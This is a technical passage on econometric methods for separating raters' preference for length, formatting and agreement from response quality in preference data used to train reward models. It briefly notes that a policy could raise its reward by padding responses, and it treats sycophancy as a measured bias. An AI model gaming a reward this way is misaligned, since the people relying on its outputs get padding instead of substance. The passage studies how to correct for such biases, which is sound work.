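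Random templates are better suited to estimating the effect of format. With the amount of formatting in the denominator, the ratio would estimate how much annotators like formatting. The developer could then subtract that preference from the reward.

An instrument for quality would have to improve the content without changing its presentation. Giving the model a reliable reference document for a random half of the prompts might come close, although the answers could also become longer. The ratio would also require a measure of quality, which could be noisy because random noise is unrelated to which prompts get the document and drops out of the covariance. Fokoué's paper does not test the templates.

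### Differences between models

A model that writes long answers to some prompts usually writes long answers to others, so its average length on unrelated prompts could serve as a Hausman-type instrument. The objection to Hausman's instrument applies here too, since some models may write longer answers because they are more thorough. If models differ as much in average substance as in average padding, the estimate in the running example is again 0.7. The instrument would be useful only if differences in length between models came mostly from padding.

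Randomly assigning the model that answers ensures independence, because it stops users with harder questions from choosing the stronger model. But it does not isolate any one attribute, because models differ in many ways that affect choices. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized fine-tuning, the personalized model's responses were about a third longer than the reference model's. They also scored higher on sycophancy (by 0.53, from 2.17), relationship-seeking (by 0.72, from 2.56) and specificity (by 0.35, from 4.12). An analyst who used random assignment between these two models as an instrument for length would attribute the effects of all four differences to length.

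Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, describe the assignment of an algorithm and a change to a model's system prompt as possible instruments for a feature such as friendliness. They also propose a method that needs no special experiment. Because language models generate text partly at random, a company can record a second response that the user could have received but didn't, along with the relative probability of the two. The user saw one response rather than the other by chance, so the method removes bias from differences between users.

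This doesn't separate length from quality, however. Athey and colleagues say that their estimate covers the feature together with whatever else varies with it in the system's output. In the running example, this combined effect would be 0.7. That is the right figure for a company deciding whether to favor the longer responses its model already writes, but correcting the reward requires the effect of length alone, which is 0.2. The method also helps less with preference data than with other data, because the same annotator sees both responses.

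### Changing the user's stated opinion

A more promising candidate for sycophancy is the opinion that the user expresses in the prompt, which a developer can randomize while keeping the two responses fixed. Suppose response A dates an event to 1919 and response B dates it to 1920. A random half of the annotators see a prompt in which the user believes the date was 1919, and the other half see one in which the user believes it was 1920. The accuracy, length and formatting of the responses are the same for both groups, but the response that agrees with the user changes.

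If A wins 70% of the time when the user agrees with it and 58% when the user agrees with B, its lead in utility is 0.85 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, a difference of 0.53. From the second case to the first, A gains the advantage of agreement and B loses it, so the difference is twice the taste for agreement, which is about 0.26.

Fein and colleagues changed the user's message in a similar way to test reward models. The exclusion restriction could fail with human annotators, who may treat the user's opinion as evidence about the right answer, especially on hard questions. They might also dislike a response that ignores what the user said, even if they don't mind disagreement.

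The developer could check for the first problem by attributing the opinion to someone else, as in "My colleague thinks it was 1920". If this changes choices as much as attributing it to the user does, annotators are probably using the opinion as evidence. The design also measures the taste of annotators who imagine being the user, and people may like agreement more when they actually hold the belief.

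Generating new responses for each version of the prompt would weaken the design. A model given a mistaken opinion may explain more, hedge more or give a wrong answer, and each of these could affect choices separately from agreement with that opinion.

### Response time as a test case

No published study appears to have used an instrument for length, formatting or sycophancy in preference data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the econometric work connecting choice models to preference training as an emerging literature of working papers. The closest application, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), concerns response time and studies blind votes on the French comparison site compar:IA.

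They first estimated how slow each answer was compared with others of the same length from the same model. Their instrument was the average slowness of that model's answers to other visitors on the same day. This resembles a Hausman instrument, but it varies because of server congestion, which is less likely to depend on the model's quality.

The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes when it takes about 2.7 times as long as usual, based on 80,205 votes. The first row treats a pair of models separately depending on which side each appeared on, and the second row combines the two arrangements.

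| Comparison | Ordinary regression (standard error) | With the instrument (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right positions treated separately | +0.2 points (0.4) | −2.9 points (2.5) |
| Positions grouped together | −1.0 points (0.4) | −6.6 points (3.2) |

Chen and colleagues prefer the first comparison, which shows no clear effect of slowness. The instrumented estimates differ enough that the size of any penalty for slow answers remains uncertain.

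Their checks show how an analyst can look for violations. On congested days, prompts were no longer than usual and visitors were no more experienced, which supports independence. But an instrument based on raw response times also predicted longer answers, so they adjusted it for length. Even then, reasoning models displayed less of their reasoning on congested days, which might have affected votes because visitors could see this text. When Chen and colleagues removed their controls for answer length and reasoning from the second comparison, the instrumented estimate changed only from −6.6 to −7.4 points.

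In the same data, an answer 2.7 times as long won 13.9 percentage points more often, but this estimate did not use an instrument for length. An instrument that lengthened responses would also make visitors wait longer, so the estimated effect of length would include any effect of waiting. For a doubling of the wait, Chen and colleagues' preferred 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. Waiting is therefore unlikely to make length look much more appealing than it is, but could make length look less appealing.

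How the text appears on screen may matter more. The site chose at random whether to show a new answer as the model wrote it or replay a stored one almost instantly. Replaying lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, so a study of length should display all responses in the same way.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it explains little of the variation in the attribute. Analysts usually measure its strength with the F-statistic from the first regression, and often treat a value below 10 as a warning. Chen and colleagues' instrument had an F-statistic of 469 in their preferred comparison, so it was far from weak. But the standard error of the resulting estimate was about six times that of the ordinary regression, because congestion explains only a little of the variation in response time. Matching the ordinary regression's precision would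 take roughly 40 times as many votes.

A violation of exclusion causes more bias when the instrument is weak. Suppose an instruction raises quality by 0.03 and length by 0.1 units. The bias is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3, the same as when z raised quality by 0.3 and length by a full unit. This could be a problem for instructions about length, since *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned models consistently struggle to follow explicit length requirements.

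Using many weak instruments together also pulls the final estimate toward the uncorrected one, because the first regression partly fits noise. As a rough rule, the share of the original bias that remains is 1 divided by the F-statistic. With an F-statistic of 5, the estimate in the running example would be about 0.2 + 0.5 / 5 = 0.3.

Economists encounter weak instruments even in well-studied markets. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) examined which firms set the retail price of yogurt. Some commonly used sets of instruments were so weak that the test could hardly distinguish between the competing explanations. The paper also warns that pooling every available source of variation can dilute the strong instruments. A developer would therefore probably learn more from one instruction that reliably changes length than from fifty templates that barely change it.

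### Which responses the instrument changes

An instrument provides information only about the responses it changes. Suppose annotators' taste for length is 0.4 for explanations and zero for factual answers, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average taste is 0.2. If an instruction to be detailed adds 3 units of length to explanations but only 1 to factual answers, the estimate is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 × length from every score would undercorrect explanations and overcorrect factual answers.

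A token limit is even more selective, because it affects only responses that would otherwise exceed it. An estimate from responses of around 1,000 words may be little help in judging whether annotators prefer 100 words to 50.

The value of length may also depend on quality that the analyst cannot observe. Annotators might welcome an extra paragraph in a thoughtful answer but resent it in a poor one. Gandhi, Kim and Petrin (2011), in *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models*, show that the standard instrumental-variable method can fail when price interacts with unobserved demand in this way. They found evidence of such interactions in the car data used by Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, and allowing for them made estimated demand significantly more sensitive to price.

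### One instrument for each attribute

Many instruments change several surface attributes at once. Suppose annotators gain 0.2 in utility per unit of length and 0.3 per unit of list formatting. If an instruction to be detailed adds 1 unit of length and 0.5 units of list formatting, it raises utility by 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. An analyst who treats the instruction as an instrument for length alone would estimate a taste for length of 0.35 rather than 0.2.

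A second instrument can fix this. Suppose a list template adds 1 unit of lists and 0.2 units of length, which raises utility by 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34. The analyst now has two equations:

taste for length + 0.5 × taste for lists = 0.35

0.2 × taste for length + taste for lists = 0.34

The solution is 0.2 for length and 0.3 for lists. The analyst can find it because the two instruments change length and lists in different proportions. If both added half a unit of lists per unit of length, the second equation would repeat the first, and the analyst could not separate the taste for length from the taste for lists.

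Each additional attribute requires another instrument. Many could be needed, since *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, each of which also carries some information about quality. If the developer has overlooked an attribute that annotators care about, that attribute must stay the same when the instruments change. Otherwise, the estimates for the other attributes will include part of its effect.

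## How does a control function work in a model of pairwise choice?

A control function avoids the shrinkage that comes from putting predicted lengths into a logit. The analyst keeps the actual lengths and adds a term built from the part of length that the instrument does not predict. If the instrument is valid, length is correlated with unmeasured quality only through this unpredicted part. Once the model includes the added term, the coefficient on length no longer includes the effect of quality.

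### Petrin and Train's method

Econometricians had used control functions in other models since the late 1970s. Petrin and Train set out a version for consumers choosing among several products, in which price is the endogenous attribute. It has four steps:

1. Regress price on the instruments and on the recorded features that are unrelated to unobserved utility.
2. Keep the residual for each product, which is its actual price minus its predicted price.
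3. Estimate the choice model with the actual price, the recorded features and the residual.
4. Bootstrap both regressions to get standard errors.

In its simplest form, the utility in step 3 is:

U = b × price + recorded features + λ × residual + remaining error

Suppose a cable package costs $5 a month more than its channels and the instruments predict. Its programming may be better in some way the analyst has not recorded. λ measures how much more appealing such packages are for each dollar of unexplained price.

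To see why this works, write the first regression as:

price = part predicted by the instrument + μ

Here μ is the true residual. The method assumes that the instrument is independent of μ and unobserved quality taken together. Among products with the same μ, prices differ only because of the instrument, which is unrelated to their unobserved quality. Price is therefore as good as random within this group.

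The choice model then has to account only for how average quality changes with μ. Split unobserved quality into two parts:

unobserved quality = λ × μ + remainder

If quality and μ are jointly normal, the average quality at a given μ is a linear function of μ, and the remainder is independent of μ. The remainder is also independent of the instrument. It is therefore independent of price, which consists of μ and the part predicted from the instrument. If the relationship is curved, the analyst can add terms such as μ².

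The bootstrap is necessary because the residuals are estimates, but standard logit software treats them as known data. The analyst repeatedly draws a new sample from the data with replacement and reruns both regressions. The spread of the resulting coefficients gives the standard errors. In their 2003 working paper, Petrin and Train found that accounting for estimation error in the first regression raised the standard errors on price, the residuals and the product attributes by 50% to 100%. If several comparisons in the preference data share a prompt, the analyst should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's comparisons together.

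### Demand for television

Petrin and Train tested the method on their television data, using the prices that the same cable operator charged elsewhere as instruments. Each household could use an antenna, buy basic or extended cable, add premium channels, or get a satellite dish.

They also estimated the model with the fixed-effects method of Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, which gives each product in each market its own constant. The table compares the results.

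| | Uncorrected | Control function | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price coefficient, lowest income group | −0.0202 | −0.1003 | −0.0922 |
| Price coefficient, highest income group | +0.0106 | −0.0692 | −0.0569 |
| Effect of an extra cable channel | −0.0023 | +0.0026 | +0.0017 |
| Price elasticity of basic and extended cable | – | −1.08 | −0.97 |

Without a correction, price had a positive effect for three of the five income groups, which together made up more than half of the households. The model also implied that people disliked having more channels. Both corrections made the price effect negative for every group. An elasticity of −1.08 means that a 1% increase in the price of basic and extended cable would reduce its share of households by about 1.08%.

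The correction made the estimates much less precise. The standard error on the base price coefficient rose from 0.0047 to 0.0471. The coefficients on the two residuals were 0.083 and 0.093, both positive as expected. Petrin and Train call them significant, but they are only 1.7 and 1.9 times their standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The two corrections give similar results, so the simpler method loses little in this case. Other researchers found the same for margarine and DVDs, according to the working paper. But both television estimates rely on the same instruments, so their agreement is not evidence that those instruments are valid.

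### The version for response pairs

The following is a derivation, because no published work appears to have applied a control function with an instrument to preference data. The closest existing method, DeconfoundLM from *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), removes the influence of confounders from the reward. It requires the developer to have observed those confounders, whereas a control function is meant for unmeasured quality.

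Suppose a developer randomly instructs the model to add wordiness to some responses and records the instruction. The first regression is:

length = usual length for the prompt + π × instruction + μ

Taking the difference between two responses removes the usual length for the prompt. The developer can therefore regress the difference in length on the difference in instructions, and put the residual into the choice model:

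P(A over B) = σ( b × difference in length + λ × difference in residuals )

In the running example, the recorded instrument is z, the wordiness that adds nothing. Length is z + m, so the first regression has a slope of 1 and its residual is m, the substance. Utility can be written as:

utility = 0.2 × length + 1 × residual + e + logistic error

The model now omits only one part of quality, e, which is the merit that takes no extra words and is unrelated to length. A logit fitted to the choices gives the length difference a coefficient of about 0.185 and the residual a coefficient of about 0.923.

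Including the residual lets the model's prediction depend on the source of a difference in length as well as its size. Suppose A is 2 units longer than B. A logit with length as its only variable predicts that A wins about 77% of the time, wherever the extra length comes from. With the control function, it predicts 59% if the whole difference comes from the instruction and 90% if none of it does.

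### Why both coefficients are too small

The true values are 0.2 and 1, so the logit has shrunk both by a factor of about 0.923. The same kind of shrinkage occurred when the analyst left out quality, but it is smaller here because only e is left out.

Guevara and Ben-Akiva, in *Change of Scale and Forecasting with the Control-function Method in Logit Models*, approximate the factor as 1 / √(1 + 3v/π²), where v is the variance of whatever part of quality the control function leaves in the error. With v = 0.5, this gives 0.932. Another common approximation uses 0.346 in place of 3/π², which is about 0.304, and gives:

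1 / √(1 + 0.346 × 0.5) ≈ 0.923

An exact calculation puts both coefficients a further 1% to 2% lower. The factor is the same for length and the residual, however, so the ratio is still correct:

0.185 / 0.923 = 0.2

Guevara and Ben-Akiva note that transport researchers usually care about ratios, such as the amount travelers would pay to save an hour. The common factor may not matter for training a policy either. Kallus shows that if a developer limits how far the policy may move from the starting model, multiplying the reward by a constant does not change the best policy. If the developer instead uses a fixed penalty weight, multiplying the reward by 0.923 has the same effect as raising the penalty by about 8%.

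The factor does matter if the developer takes b from this small model and subtracts b × length from the scores of a separate reward model. A reward model that captures e has a smaller error term, so the right coefficient on length is 0.2, not 0.185.

In principle, the analyst can estimate the original scale. One of Petrin and Train's versions adds a normally distributed term to utility and estimates its spread, which is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 in the running example. But choices contain little information about this spread. For basic and extended cable, Petrin and Train estimated it at 0.05 with a standard error of 1.4.

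### Which part of the score to keep

If the developer has decided that a taste for length should not count, the only term to remove is b × length. The residual term is there to correct the coefficient on length, but it should stay because it represents the quality that accompanies length. In the running example, removing both terms would leave only e, which ranks the better response higher in about 70% of pairs. Subtracting the whole trend in length, the overcorrection that post-hoc calibration can produce, still ranks about 80% of pairs correctly.

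λ measures the average quality that accompanies one unit of unexplained length, and some of that length may be padding. Suppose half of the variance in wordiness comes from the recorded instruction and half from the model's own habits. The residual is then substance plus habitual padding, with a variance of 1.5 and a covariance with quality of 1. Before any shrinkage, λ falls to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, while the coefficient on length stays at 0.2. The ratio of the length coefficient to λ therefore rises to 0.3. This ratio equals the taste for length relative to quality only when all the unexplained length is substance.

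For this reason, the residual can't serve as the quality score for new responses. A policy could raise it by padding out of habit. The developer needs a neural reward model that reads the text, which could be trained with this loss:

loss = −log σ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) + b × difference in length )

Here s is the network's score, which the developer keeps. The developer has to fix b in advance using the small choice model. If the network learned b together with s, its value would be arbitrary, because the network can compute length from the text. For example, adding 0.1 × length to s and lowering b by 0.1 would leave every prediction unchanged.

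A similar problem arises if the loss includes the residual. If the network can detect substance, the residual term, rather than s, could end up predicting the choices that depend on substance. The developer would then discard some of the quality along with the residual.

Leaving the residual out has a cost when the network represents quality imperfectly, because s will use length as a substitute for what the network misses. Suppose, as before, that the network's measure of quality contains noise with a variance of 1. Even with b correctly fixed at 0.2, the score becomes:

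s = 0.5 × measured quality + 0.25 × length

The developer can detect this by regressing the scores on length and the first-stage residual. Scores are numbers rather than choices, so the regression is linear. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) explain in *Control Function and Related Methods* that a control function in a linear regression gives exactly the same answer as two-stage least squares. The coefficient on length is 0.25, with no shrinkage. The developer can then subtract 0.25 × length from each score so that padding no longer raises it. The same regression would also reveal the small effect of length on the scores that remains if the developer uses b = 0.185.

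This last correction lowers accuracy on existing pairs from about 80% to 78%, because length helps predict quality there. It is still likely to be worthwhile for training a policy, because a policy can add padding without adding substance.

Neither the post-hoc calibration by Huang and colleagues nor the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses an instrument. In the second method, a small separate model learns the relationship between length and reward, which can be curved, and the developer uses it to remove the bias. A curve is more realistic than a straight line because the tenth extra paragraph probably adds less appeal than the first. But a more flexible curve still cannot separate raters' taste for length from the substance of longer responses, whereas adding an instrument and a residual could.

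The residual also matters for predicting choices. To predict the effect of padding a response, the analyst should increase its length and hold its residual fixed, since padding doesn't change the substance. Guevara and Ben-Akiva show that the common shortcut of dropping the residual and rescaling the other coefficients can badly bias forecasts. The residual is correlated with price, so leaving it out affects expensive products more than cheap ones.

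### When earlier choices determine the next pair

A control function can also correct for endogeneity in surveys that adapt to people's answers. Guevara and Hess (2019), in *A control-function approach to correct for endogeneity in discrete choice models*, study surveys that start from a real choice, make the chosen option worse and improve the others. In one of their examples, someone who took the bus is asked to imagine a bus trip that takes 10% longer and costs 30% more, while driving becomes faster and cheaper. The survey therefore shows worse bus trips to people with unrecorded reasons to like the bus, which makes time and cost endogenous.

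The method uses the times and costs of the original trip as instruments. It regresses the altered values on the original ones and adds the residuals to the choice model. In simulations and real data, it was more robust than an earlier method that modeled both choices jointly. The earlier method could fail when a person's survey answers were correlated for another reason.

The same problem could affect preference data if an interface showed shorter responses to annotators who had previously chosen long ones. The original lengths might then serve as instruments for the adapted lengths. This would remove the bias from adaptation, but not the bias from substance, since better original responses may also be longer.

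### Testing the assumptions

The residual provides a simple test of whether an attribute is endogenous. If the attribute is exogenous, the residual should not help predict choices once the model includes the attribute itself. Kim and Petrin (2013) develop tests of this kind for prices in *Tests for Price Endogeneity in Differentiated Product Models*.

The test may be inconclusive if the instrument is weak, because the residual is then almost the same as length and the logit cannot estimate their coefficients separately with any precision.

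An invalid instrument is more dangerous because the results can look normal. Suppose again that each unit of z also raises quality by 0.3. Before shrinkage, the control function gives coefficients of 0.5 on length and 0.7 on the residual, instead of 0.2 and 1. The two sets of coefficients predict choices equally well. The ratio estimator in the linear model also gave 0.5, so the control function offers no extra protection.

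The residual from the first regression must also be independent of the instrument, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated with it. Suppose an instruction to be detailed doubles the length of every response. It adds 100 words to a 100-word answer and 400 to a 400-word answer, so residuals in words are more spread out when the model receives the instruction. Taking the logarithm of length solves this, because doubling adds the same amount to every logarithm. As Imbens and Wooldridge note, the first regression can use such a transformation even if the choice model uses ordinary length. The developer would calculate a residual for each response and then take the difference between the two residuals in each pair.

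A transformation will not help if the meaning of the residual changes. Unexplained length might be mostly substance when a model writes normally but mostly repetition when it has been told to elaborate, and one value of λ cannot describe both. Kim and Petrin, in *Revisiting instrumental variables and the classic control function approach*, point out that the classic control function assumes this does not happen, while two-stage least squares does not need that assumption. Their generalized version lets average unobserved quality depend on both the residual and the instrument, and adds the conditions that two-stage least squares uses.

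### Lists, headers and other discrete attributes

Length in words is close enough to continuous for a control function. Whether a response contains a list is not. Suppose 80% of responses contain a list when the instruction asks for one and 20% do otherwise. The first regression predicts 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves four possible residuals:

| | Response contains a list | Response contains no list |
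|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use a list | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| No such instruction | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The method depends on comparing responses that have the same residual but different values of the attribute. Here, all responses with a residual of 0.2 contain a list and none with a residual of −0.2 do. No such comparison is possible, so the estimate would depend entirely on the assumption that the residual affects utility linearly.

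Counts of headers or bold phrases have a milder version of the problem, since many responses contain none. Imbens and Wooldridge wrote in 2007 that no known two-step method gave consistent estimates for a probit with a discrete endogenous attribute. They recommended modeling the attribute and the choice jointly, and noted that some economists prefer two-stage least squares with the choice itself as the outcome. Two-stage least squares would estimate how much a list changes a response's chance of winning, but not the list's effect on utility.

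TStat's *CONTROL-FUNCTION LINEAR AND PROBIT MODELS* describes new commands in the statistics package Stata that accept yes-or-no, fractional and count attributes. The developer would still need a good model of how the instruction affects the use of lists. A mistake in that model could bias the estimate even if the developer assigned the instruction at random.

### When the taste for length depends on quality

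The models so far assume that everyone has the same taste for length, regardless of the response's other qualities. A control function can also allow for interactions like those that Gandhi, Kim and Petrin found between car prices and unobserved demand.

Suppose the taste for length is 0.2 + 0.1 × residual. It is then 0.3 for a response with a residual of 1 and 0.1 for one with a residual of −1. The developer can allow for this by adding length × residual to each response's utility:

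utility = 0.2 × length + residual + 0.1 × length × residual + e + logistic error

The calculation now needs a residual for each response, because the interaction term multiplies each response's length by its own residual before the two responses are compared. If A has a length of 3 and a residual of 1, and B has a length of 2 and a residual of 1, the interaction terms are 3 and 2, which differ by 1. Multiplying the difference in length by the difference in residuals would give 0. The usual length for the prompt also no longer cancels, so the first regression has to estimate it.

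The interaction also changes what the developer should remove, because there is no longer a single b. In this example, subtracting 0.2 × length would leave extra credit for length in substantial answers. The developer again has to decide whether that credit counts as quality.

Imbens and Wooldridge regard adding such interactions to a logit or probit as a practical approximation, because the resulting formula is hard to derive from an exact model of utility. Pakes (2012), who helped develop the fixed-effects method, discussed Gandhi, Kim and Petrin's approach at a conference. He considered it novel and, as far as he could tell, correct, but stressed that such an extension has to be useful with the data economists actually have. For preference data, the approach would need an instrument strong enough to estimate both the average taste for length and how that taste changes.

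### Estimating the reward without assuming a logistic curve

A model with a control function also needs a distribution for its error. In the running example, the error after the correction is e plus a logistic term, and this sum is not logistic. Petrin and Train treat the distribution as a modeling choice and recommend checking alternatives. In their television data, other forms of the control function and the error gave very similar results.

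Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization avoids choosing a distribution. It concerns the link function, the curve that turns a lead in reward into a probability of being chosen. DPO assumes that this curve is logistic, while Kallus leaves it unknown and proposes three ways to train the policy:

- Alternate between improving the policy and fitting the rising curve that best matches the choices.
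- Estimate the curve by averaging the choices in pairs with similar leads, and then use it to train the policy.
- Avoid estimating the curve by comparing pairs with other pairs, so that a pair in which A usually wins should have a larger lead for A than a pair in which it usually loses.

Kallus tested these methods on simulated choices, distorting the curve by increasing amounts. At the strongest distortion, the simulated choices were almost random when the difference in reward was small but very reliable when it was large. Across 1,000 simulations of 1,000 pairs each, DPO's results got worse as the distortion increased, and the averaging method did best at every level of distortion.

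A smaller experiment used responses to 5,000 prompts to train Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A reward model generated the choices, again through a distorted curve. DPO also deteriorated, and the method that compares pairs with other pairs was the most stable of the three. The experiment was repeated only four times, so it gives a rough indication of how the methods compare.

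These methods do not remove confounding. In the random utility version of Kallus's model, the unobserved part of utility is independent of the prompt and both responses. If an unknown curve were fitted to length alone, the estimated effect of length would still include the effect of the substance that accompanies it.

The developer could combine the two approaches by including length and its first-stage residual in the reward and leaving the curve unknown. This would not recover the scale of the coefficients, which the logit does not recover either, but the developer could still estimate their ratio, which would again be 0.2 in the running example. Nobody appears to have tried this combination, and it would still need a valid instrument and a residual independent of that instrument.

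## What can fixed effects for models, prompts and annotators remove?

Instruments and control functions depend on finding something that changes length without changing quality. Fixed effects instead absorb whatever is constant within a group, even if no one has measured it. In preference data, the groups could be language models, prompts or annotators.

### Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes's procedure

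The BLP method for estimating demand gives every product a separate constant in every market. Petrin and Train write the model in two parts:

utility of product j in market m = δ_mj + the buyer's own tastes + error

δ_mj = α × price + effect of recorded features + ξ_mj

Here ξ is the product's unmeasured quality. Everyone in a market faces the same product at the same price, so price and unmeasured quality both belong in the constant δ. The estimation has three steps:

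1. Estimate the choice model with a constant for each product in each market, except for one reference product per market.
2. Regress price on the instruments and the recorded features.
3. Regress the constants on the predicted price and the recorded features.

The method still needs an instrument, because price and ξ remain correlated in the third step. The constants move this problem from the logit to a linear regression, where an analyst can safely replace the actual price with the predicted one.

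The number of constants grows quickly. Petrin and Train's television data, with four options in each of 172 markets, require 172 × 3 = 516. Searching for that many values at once is slow, so Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes calculate them by repeating a simple update:

new δ = old δ + ln(observed share) − ln(predicted share)

Suppose 80% of people in a town buy an umbrella and the rest buy nothing, which has a utility of zero. Starting from δ = 0, the logit predicts a share of 50%. The first update adds ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 to δ, which raises the predicted share to 62%. The next adds ln(0.8 / 0.62) = 0.26, and the updates continue until δ reaches 1.39, where the predicted share is 80%.

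If all buyers have the same tastes, this repetition is unnecessary, because δ is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. When tastes vary, this shortcut usually isn't available. As Jin (2026) explains in *Estimation of BLP models with high-dimensional controls*, we can recover the constants from market shares only at the true values of the parameters that describe how tastes vary. The computer therefore has to recalculate all the constants for every trial value of those parameters.

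### Leaderboard scores as product constants

On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, each language model is a product, and its score is that product's constant, or fixed effect. These constants are easy to estimate because each can be based on thousands of votes. The scores absorb each model's average response length, so Arena's coefficient on length depends on whether a model wins more often when its response is longer than usual for that model.

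Model scores remove the bias caused by differences in average substance between models. In the running example, suppose the two responses come from different models, and the difference in the models' average substance has a variance of 1. The length difference then has a variance of 3 and a covariance with quality of 2. Regressing utility on length without model scores gives a coefficient of 0.2 + 2/3 = 0.87. Adding the scores brings it back to 0.7. The remaining bias of 0.5 comes from substance that varies between responses from the same model.

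Model scores can also make the bias worse. If the models differ in average padding instead of average substance, the regression without scores gives an estimate of 0.2 + 1/3 = 0.53. Adding the scores raises the estimate to 0.7, because they absorb the differences in padding, which were the least confounded part of the variation in length.

If a model has a habit that appears in every response, such as opening with praise, the habit's entire effect is included in the model's score. No style coefficient can separate that effect from the score, because the model never responds without the habit. The effect of the model's average response length is also included in its score unless the regression controls for length.

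BLP's third step suggests a way to estimate the taste for length from these scores. The analyst would fit the leaderboard without style controls and then run a second regression across models:

score = b × average length + effect of other recorded features + unmeasured quality

Better models may write longer responses, so this regression also needs an instrument. One option is to enter each model twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to restate the question. If the wordier versions are 0.5 units longer on average and score 0.1 higher, the estimated effect of length is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 per unit. Comparing two versions of the same model also cancels out its general quality. The instruction must still affect votes only through length.

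The same entries could test an existing style correction. If restating the question adds nothing useful, the two versions should have equal scores after the correction. With a coefficient of 0.7, the wordier version would score 0.25 lower than the other (0.5 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.25), which would show that the correction is too large.

The second regression has one observation per model, however many votes the leaderboard collects, so a leaderboard of 100 models could not separate the effects of dozens of correlated style features. Jin has developed a version of BLP for data with more product features than markets, which works if a few features account for most of the effect. That may be reasonable for style, since length had by far the largest coefficient in Arena's regression.

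### Why single responses cannot have their own constants

A constant for each response would absorb all of that response's merits, including those that differ between responses from the same model. But most responses in preference data appear in only one or two comparisons.

If response A wins its only comparison, its observed share is 100%. The BLP update then raises its constant without limit, because no finite gap between the two constants predicts a certain win. The losing response has a share of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The two constants can explain the choice perfectly for any taste for length, so the choice provides no information about that taste. Petrin and Train make the same point about prices that vary with every observation, which would require as many fixed effects as observations. A control function can still work in such data, because it replaces the separate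 constants with a single coefficient on the residual.

The alternative is to collect many judgments of the same pair, so that each prompt resembles a market with many buyers. When a pair is evenly matched, the standard error of its estimated lead is about 2 / √n, where n is the number of annotators. A standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 annotators. Labeling a whole training set this way would be extremely expensive, but a developer could collect 100 judgments for each of a few hundred pairs and then regress the estimated leads on length using an instrument.

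### Which prompt and annotator effects cancel

Prompts and annotators need no constants of their own in most cases, because anything that adds equally to both utilities, such as an interesting question or a generous mood, cancels within a pair. An annotator's personal taste for length does not cancel, because it multiplies length. If b_n is the difference between annotator n's taste and the average, then:

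difference in utility = (b + b_n) × difference in length + difference in quality + difference in error

A prompt can also change how much length is worth. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompt effects are rarely just additive, and give an example in which each type of task has its own ideal degree of conciseness. The same idea works with length:

utility from length = −k × (length − ideal length)²

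The difference between two responses is then:

−k × (length of A − length of B) × (length of A + length of B − 2 × ideal length)

The ideal length does not cancel. Suppose k is 0.1, with length in hundreds of words, and the responses have 250 and 150 words. If the task is a summary with an ideal length of 100 words, the longer response has 0.1 × 1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2 less utility than the shorter one. If it is a story with an ideal length of 800 words, the longer response has 0.1 × 1 × (16 − 4) = 1.2 more. A developer would need a separate length coefficient for each type of task, or a curve like this one, to represent both effects.

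Some annotators may tend to choose whichever response appears on the left. This tendency does not cancel when the two responses are compared, because it favors one of them. Giving each annotator a constant for it can bias the estimates. If every annotator makes only two comparisons, a logit with these constants estimates coefficients at twice their true size, and recruiting more annotators does not reduce the bias. A simpler solution is to randomize which response appears on the left, so that position is unrelated to length.

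### Personal slopes on length

Tastes that multiply length do not cancel, so the natural extension is to give each annotator, or each group of annotators, a separate length coefficient. In the earlier example of medical experts and other users, the average of the two groups' coefficients, weighted by group size, would recover the true average taste of 0.1, whereas the pooled regression gave 0.25. The developer could then train the reward model with the loss that corrects for a fixed taste b, replacing b with each person's own coefficient, b + b_n.

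Unmeasured quality still biases personal coefficients. In the running example, an annotator whose true taste is 0.2 would get an estimate of 0.7, and one whose true taste is zero would get 0.5. Both estimates are too high by 0.5, though the difference between them is correct if both annotators value quality equally and see similar pairs.

They also require many comparisons from each person. Even if the analyst in the running example could measure quality exactly, the standard error of one annotator's length coefficient would be about 0.2 after 100 comparisons, which is as large as the average taste for length. After ten comparisons it would be about 0.65, so the estimate would be mostly noise.

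Statisticians deal with this by moving each person's estimate part of the way toward the average, which they call shrinkage. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to the way people use rating scales. The weight on a person's own estimate is:

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If true length tastes have a standard deviation of 0.2 and someone's estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the weight is 0.5. An annotator with an estimated taste of 0.6, in a population with an average of 0.2, would therefore get 0.4.

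Raj's method gives each rater a slope and an offset that convert the reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. It does not estimate tastes for length. The table shows the typical error in predicting new ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM, who had given between 6 and 144 ratings each.

| Method | Error in rating points | Change from shared conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
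| Separate estimates for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate estimates with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of this gain does not help with pairwise comparisons. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. A rater's offset cancels when the same rater compares two responses, and a positive slope cannot change which response scores higher. The model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both with and without the personal adjustments. A personal slope on length could change the ranking, since it adds more to the longer response.

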